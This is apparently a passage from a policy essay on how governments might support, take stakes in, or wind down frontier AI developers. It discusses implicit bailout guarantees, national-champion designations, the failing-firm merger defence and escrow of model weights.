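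A guarantee can have similar effects when nobody has announced it. Suppose lenders want to earn 5 per cent on average and think a developer has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. They have to charge an interest rate *r* such that

0.9 × (1 + *r*) = 1.05,

or 16.7 per cent. If they believe that there is an even chance of the government repaying them after a default, they need only 10.5 per cent. On a debt of $20 billion, the developer saves about $1.2 billion a year, which is roughly what the fourth developer in the invented market earns in profit. No legislature voted for this subsidy, and a newcomer that nobody expects the government to save still pays 16.7 per cent.

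Denying the guarantee may not remove it. The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sold bonds with a notice that the government did not guarantee them. Investors assumed the government would pay anyway, and in 2008 it took over both companies and eventually put in nearly $190 billion. A minister who has promised never to rescue a developer may likewise give in when hospitals are about to lose their AI service. Lenders will believe the promise only if the government can let the developer fail without hospitals losing that service.

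Bank supervisors can also reduce pressure for bailouts in advance. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend capital and concentration requirements that limit how much banks can have at stake in AI. A bank that holds little of a developer's debt has less reason to lobby for a rescue.

### No rescue, and fewer rivals

Scherer opposes any bailout. He argues that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the American economy, that technology companies are not like banks, and that other policies would deal better with the effects of a crash. The IMF's findings cast some doubt on his distinction between technology companies and banks, since a developer's failure could damage the companies and lenders that fund it. That risk is a reason to protect the financial system, but a central bank can do so without keeping the developer in business.

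In early 2026 he wrote that the AI industry's revenue would have to grow by orders of magnitude within a few years to repay its debts, but Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was running at seven times its 2025 rate. Although this growth weakens his claim that AI is a bubble, it does little to support bailouts, because a company that can cover its own costs doesn't need one. His objection about moral hazard applies whether or not there is a bubble.

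Wheeler warns that in a bust, if the government refuses a bailout and does nothing else, the companies with the most money can buy the failed developer's technology cheaply and hire its researchers. Scherer and Wheeler can both be right, because a government can refuse to save a company's owners without approving a takeover by its biggest rival.

### Public shares in private developers

In July 2026 OpenAI reportedly offered the US government a 5 per cent stake. When interviewers asked President Trump in September why the government didn't take shares in the frontier developers, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that", though he ruled out nationalising them. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in that company.

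The main argument for public shares is that taxpayers who bear a risk should also share the reward. Suppose a government lends $1 billion to each of ten young developers, but three fail and repay nothing. The other seven would have to pay 43 per cent interest for the government to break even, and that rate might ruin some of them. If the government held a small share in each developer, one great success could cover the losses. When the US government guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, it received *warrants*, or rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Chrysler recovered, and the government sold the warrants for $311 million in 1983.

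In an earlier Brookings article, Wheeler argues that the public should receive its return as fair access. In the 1860s Congress gave railway companies land and 30-year loans in exchange for low rates on the government's own freight. Farmers in towns with a single line had no such protection, and could pay twice as much per unit of weight for a short journey as for a longer one on a route with competing railways. Congress created a regulator in 1887, a quarter of a century after the subsidies began. A government that pays for an AI data centre could avoid that delay by setting a condition, before the first payment, that all users get access on open and equal terms. This would benefit competitors and customers without making the state a shareholder.

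The US government already owns stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato's Tad DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. He also objects that the administration acquired the shares without congressional approval, whereas Congress authorised the investments in banks during the 2008 crisis.

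The conflict could be large in AI. Scherer puts OpenAI's value in early 2026 at $840 billion, so a 5 per cent stake would have been worth $42 billion. If a regulator ordered a pause in training that cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $4.2 billion on paper. Officials might still order the pause, but the finance ministry would have a reason to argue against it.

If a government held equal stakes in every frontier developer, it would have no reason to favour one over another. But it would have a reason to favour all of them over newcomers and open models, because competition from these would lower prices and so reduce the value of its shares.

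If a state owns part of a developer, buys its models and regulates it, officials can respond to a refused request by voting against the company's managers, moving a contract elsewhere or delaying an approval. They may never have to threaten any of this, because the managers can foresee it. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Days later he announced that Tan had agreed to his suggestion of a 10 per cent government stake. The agreement may have been good for Intel, but Tan had reason to fear for his job when he negotiated it.

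If every frontier developer were in that position, the public would lose much of the protection against abuse of power that having several developers is supposed to provide.

Sharma raises a different objection in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, arguing that public stakes weaken market discipline on risk-takers and would inflate the AI bubble further. Non-voting shares would reduce political control but would not meet this objection, since investors could still infer from the government's ownership that it would not let the company fail. The government should therefore take warrants when it has to provide support for some other reason, put them under independent management and set a date for selling them. It has much less reason to buy into a healthy developer, whose profits it can already tax.

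### National champions

A government can favour a company without taking a stake in it. In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen "national champions" in AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* lists the likely benefits as faster export licences, help with operations abroad and access to federal financing. At the time, the government was also defending in court its decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

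On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a first group of 33 consortia that would sell American AI abroad. The consortia had 19 lead companies, and industry groups had submitted 78 applications, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. This is much broader than choosing one national champion. Selected consortia get government help with sales but are not guaranteed contracts, because foreign buyers can still refuse.

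The rules nevertheless suited companies with many partners, because each package had to include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, the final choice depended on whether the Commerce Secretary, after consulting other officials, judged a package to be in the national interest. It is much harder for an applicant to prove that an official misjudged the national interest than to show that its package includes all five components.

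A second route, open since 30 November, should make entry easier. Companies can now apply for help with a single deal without offering everything (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Observers should check whether small firms win places this way, and whether lenders start charging the designated companies lower interest rates. Lower rates would suggest that lenders see the designation as an implied guarantee.

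### When a developer runs out of cash

The official dealing with the failing developer now has to decide what to do. Suppose the company has enough cash for eight weeks, owes $15 billion and needs $5 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market leader offers $8 billion for it, and a phone maker with no frontier model of its own offers $3 billion. Selling the chips and other assets piecemeal would raise $2 billion.

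A rescue would keep the developer going for now, but in a market with room for only three developers, it would soon need another rescue. A simple loan would also protect the shareholders and lenders who misjudged the risk. In the stricter rescue of General Motors in 2009, the American government financed the carmaker through bankruptcy and the old shareholders lost almost everything, but taxpayers still lost more than $10 billion. Buyers still wanted similar cars a year later, while an AI developer's best model may be out of date in that time.

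The leader could ask to buy the company under the *failing-firm defence*, which allows a merger that would otherwise reduce competition if one of the firms would have left the market anyway. The US antitrust agencies' *Merger Guidelines* (2023) require evidence of three things:

- The company can't pay its debts in the near future.
- It could not reorganise successfully in bankruptcy.
- It has tried in good faith to find another buyer that would keep its assets in the market and do less harm to competition.

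The guidelines count any offer above liquidation value as a reasonable alternative. The phone maker's $3 billion is more than the $2 billion from a piecemeal sale, so the leader's bid should fail. Creditors will complain that they are losing $5 billion, but they lent to a risky company and charged interest for that risk. Courts have taken the search for other buyers seriously. In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, defended their joint operation by arguing that one of them had been failing. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, partly because the owners had never tried to sell that paper to anyone else. Congress passed the Newspaper Preservation Act the following year.

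In an *orderly wind-down*, a court-supervised manager keeps the services running while customers move to other providers and buyers make offers. American bankruptcy law stops creditors from seizing assets in the meantime and lets the company cancel long-term computing contracts it can't afford. Cancelling them passes some of the loss to the cloud company, which is one way financial trouble can spread to other businesses.

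The service may nearly cover its costs if it doesn't have to fund new training runs. Suppose customers pay the developer $150 million a month and the models cost $120 million a month to run. When the bankruptcy becomes public, half the revenue disappears, but running costs fall by only a third, to $80 million. Security and support cost another $20 million. The manager then needs $25 million a month, or $150 million over six months. Bonuses of $250,000 for 200 essential engineers add $50 million, bringing the total to $200 million. This is 4 per cent of what a rescue would cost in its first year. A court can rank the government's loan ahead of older debts.

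| Option | Public money | Independent developers afterwards | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | $5 billion in the first year, perhaps more later | Four while payments continue | Other developers and their lenders expect the same |
| Sale to the leader | None | Three | The leader gains power over prices and customers |
| Sale to the phone maker | None at first | Four, if it can fund the next model | It may give up frontier training |
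| Wind-down without a buyer | About $200 million | Three | Staff leave before customers have moved |

The official can fund the wind-down at once, block the leader's bid and use the time to complete the sale to the phone maker. That sale should take weeks rather than months, because researchers can leave quickly. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft within days of the board dismissing Altman. Bonuses may keep the engineers who run the models, but the researchers who would build the next model will want to know who their employer will be.

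The weights need protection as well. The manager has to keep paying the security team, and the court should not let creditors sell a dangerous model to the highest bidder. For essential services, the government can arrange *escrow* in advance. A trusted third party would hold a secure copy of the weights and software and, if the developer failed, release them to the hospital or to a host that could run them.

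The phone maker might withdraw in a general downturn. If the leader then made the only bid above liquidation value and reorganisation were hopeless, the failing-firm defence could succeed, and blocking the sale would not save a competitor. The official could first look for separate buyers for the staff, the models and the customer contracts. If that failed, she could allow the sale on condition that the leader license the old models to other hosts.

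Since the 2008 crisis, large American banks have had to file plans for their own failure. A similar plan for a frontier developer would identify its essential customers, the contracts and staff needed to serve them, the people who control the model weights, and the cost of operating for six months. An outside body could test the plan once a year. Ministers would then have a practical alternative to a rescue when the company's managers asked for money.

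### Terms of support

A government that decides to support developers should let every qualified organisation apply, publish how it scored each application, and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the department. A requirement such as "has trained a frontier model" is acceptable only if the job needs it.

The programme should have at least two independent recipients, and companies with the same controlling owner should count as one. A legislature might also limit any recipient to 40 per cent of the money and reserve a fifth for first-time recipients. Dividing all the money among the existing leaders would meet the minimum number of recipients but make it harder for new developers to enter the market.

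When a support agreement ends, recipients should have to compete again for any further money. The end date is credible only if essential services can continue after support stops, so each recipient should have a tested wind-down plan before the first payment. Ministers should need a new vote of the legislature to extend support in an emergency.

Public money should never buy influence over what a developer's models say to the public. A health ministry can specify how a model answers its doctors, because that is the service it is buying. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), holding that the government may define the programme it funds but may not use the funding to control what recipients say outside it. Developers should publish any official request to change a general-purpose model's answers,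 with exceptions for genuine security secrets. The department that awards the money should have no part in regulating the recipients.

Finally, the government should publish a single set of accounts covering loans, guarantees, shares, tax relief, computing time and contracts, since a company can receive all of them from different departments. The accounts should record each guarantee at its expected cost when officials sign it. The guarantee for the $20 billion training run would appear as a $10 billion cost in its first year, even though the government had not paid anything. If the accounts show the same companies receiving help year after year while newcomers receive none, the legislature should stop the payments and reopen the competition.
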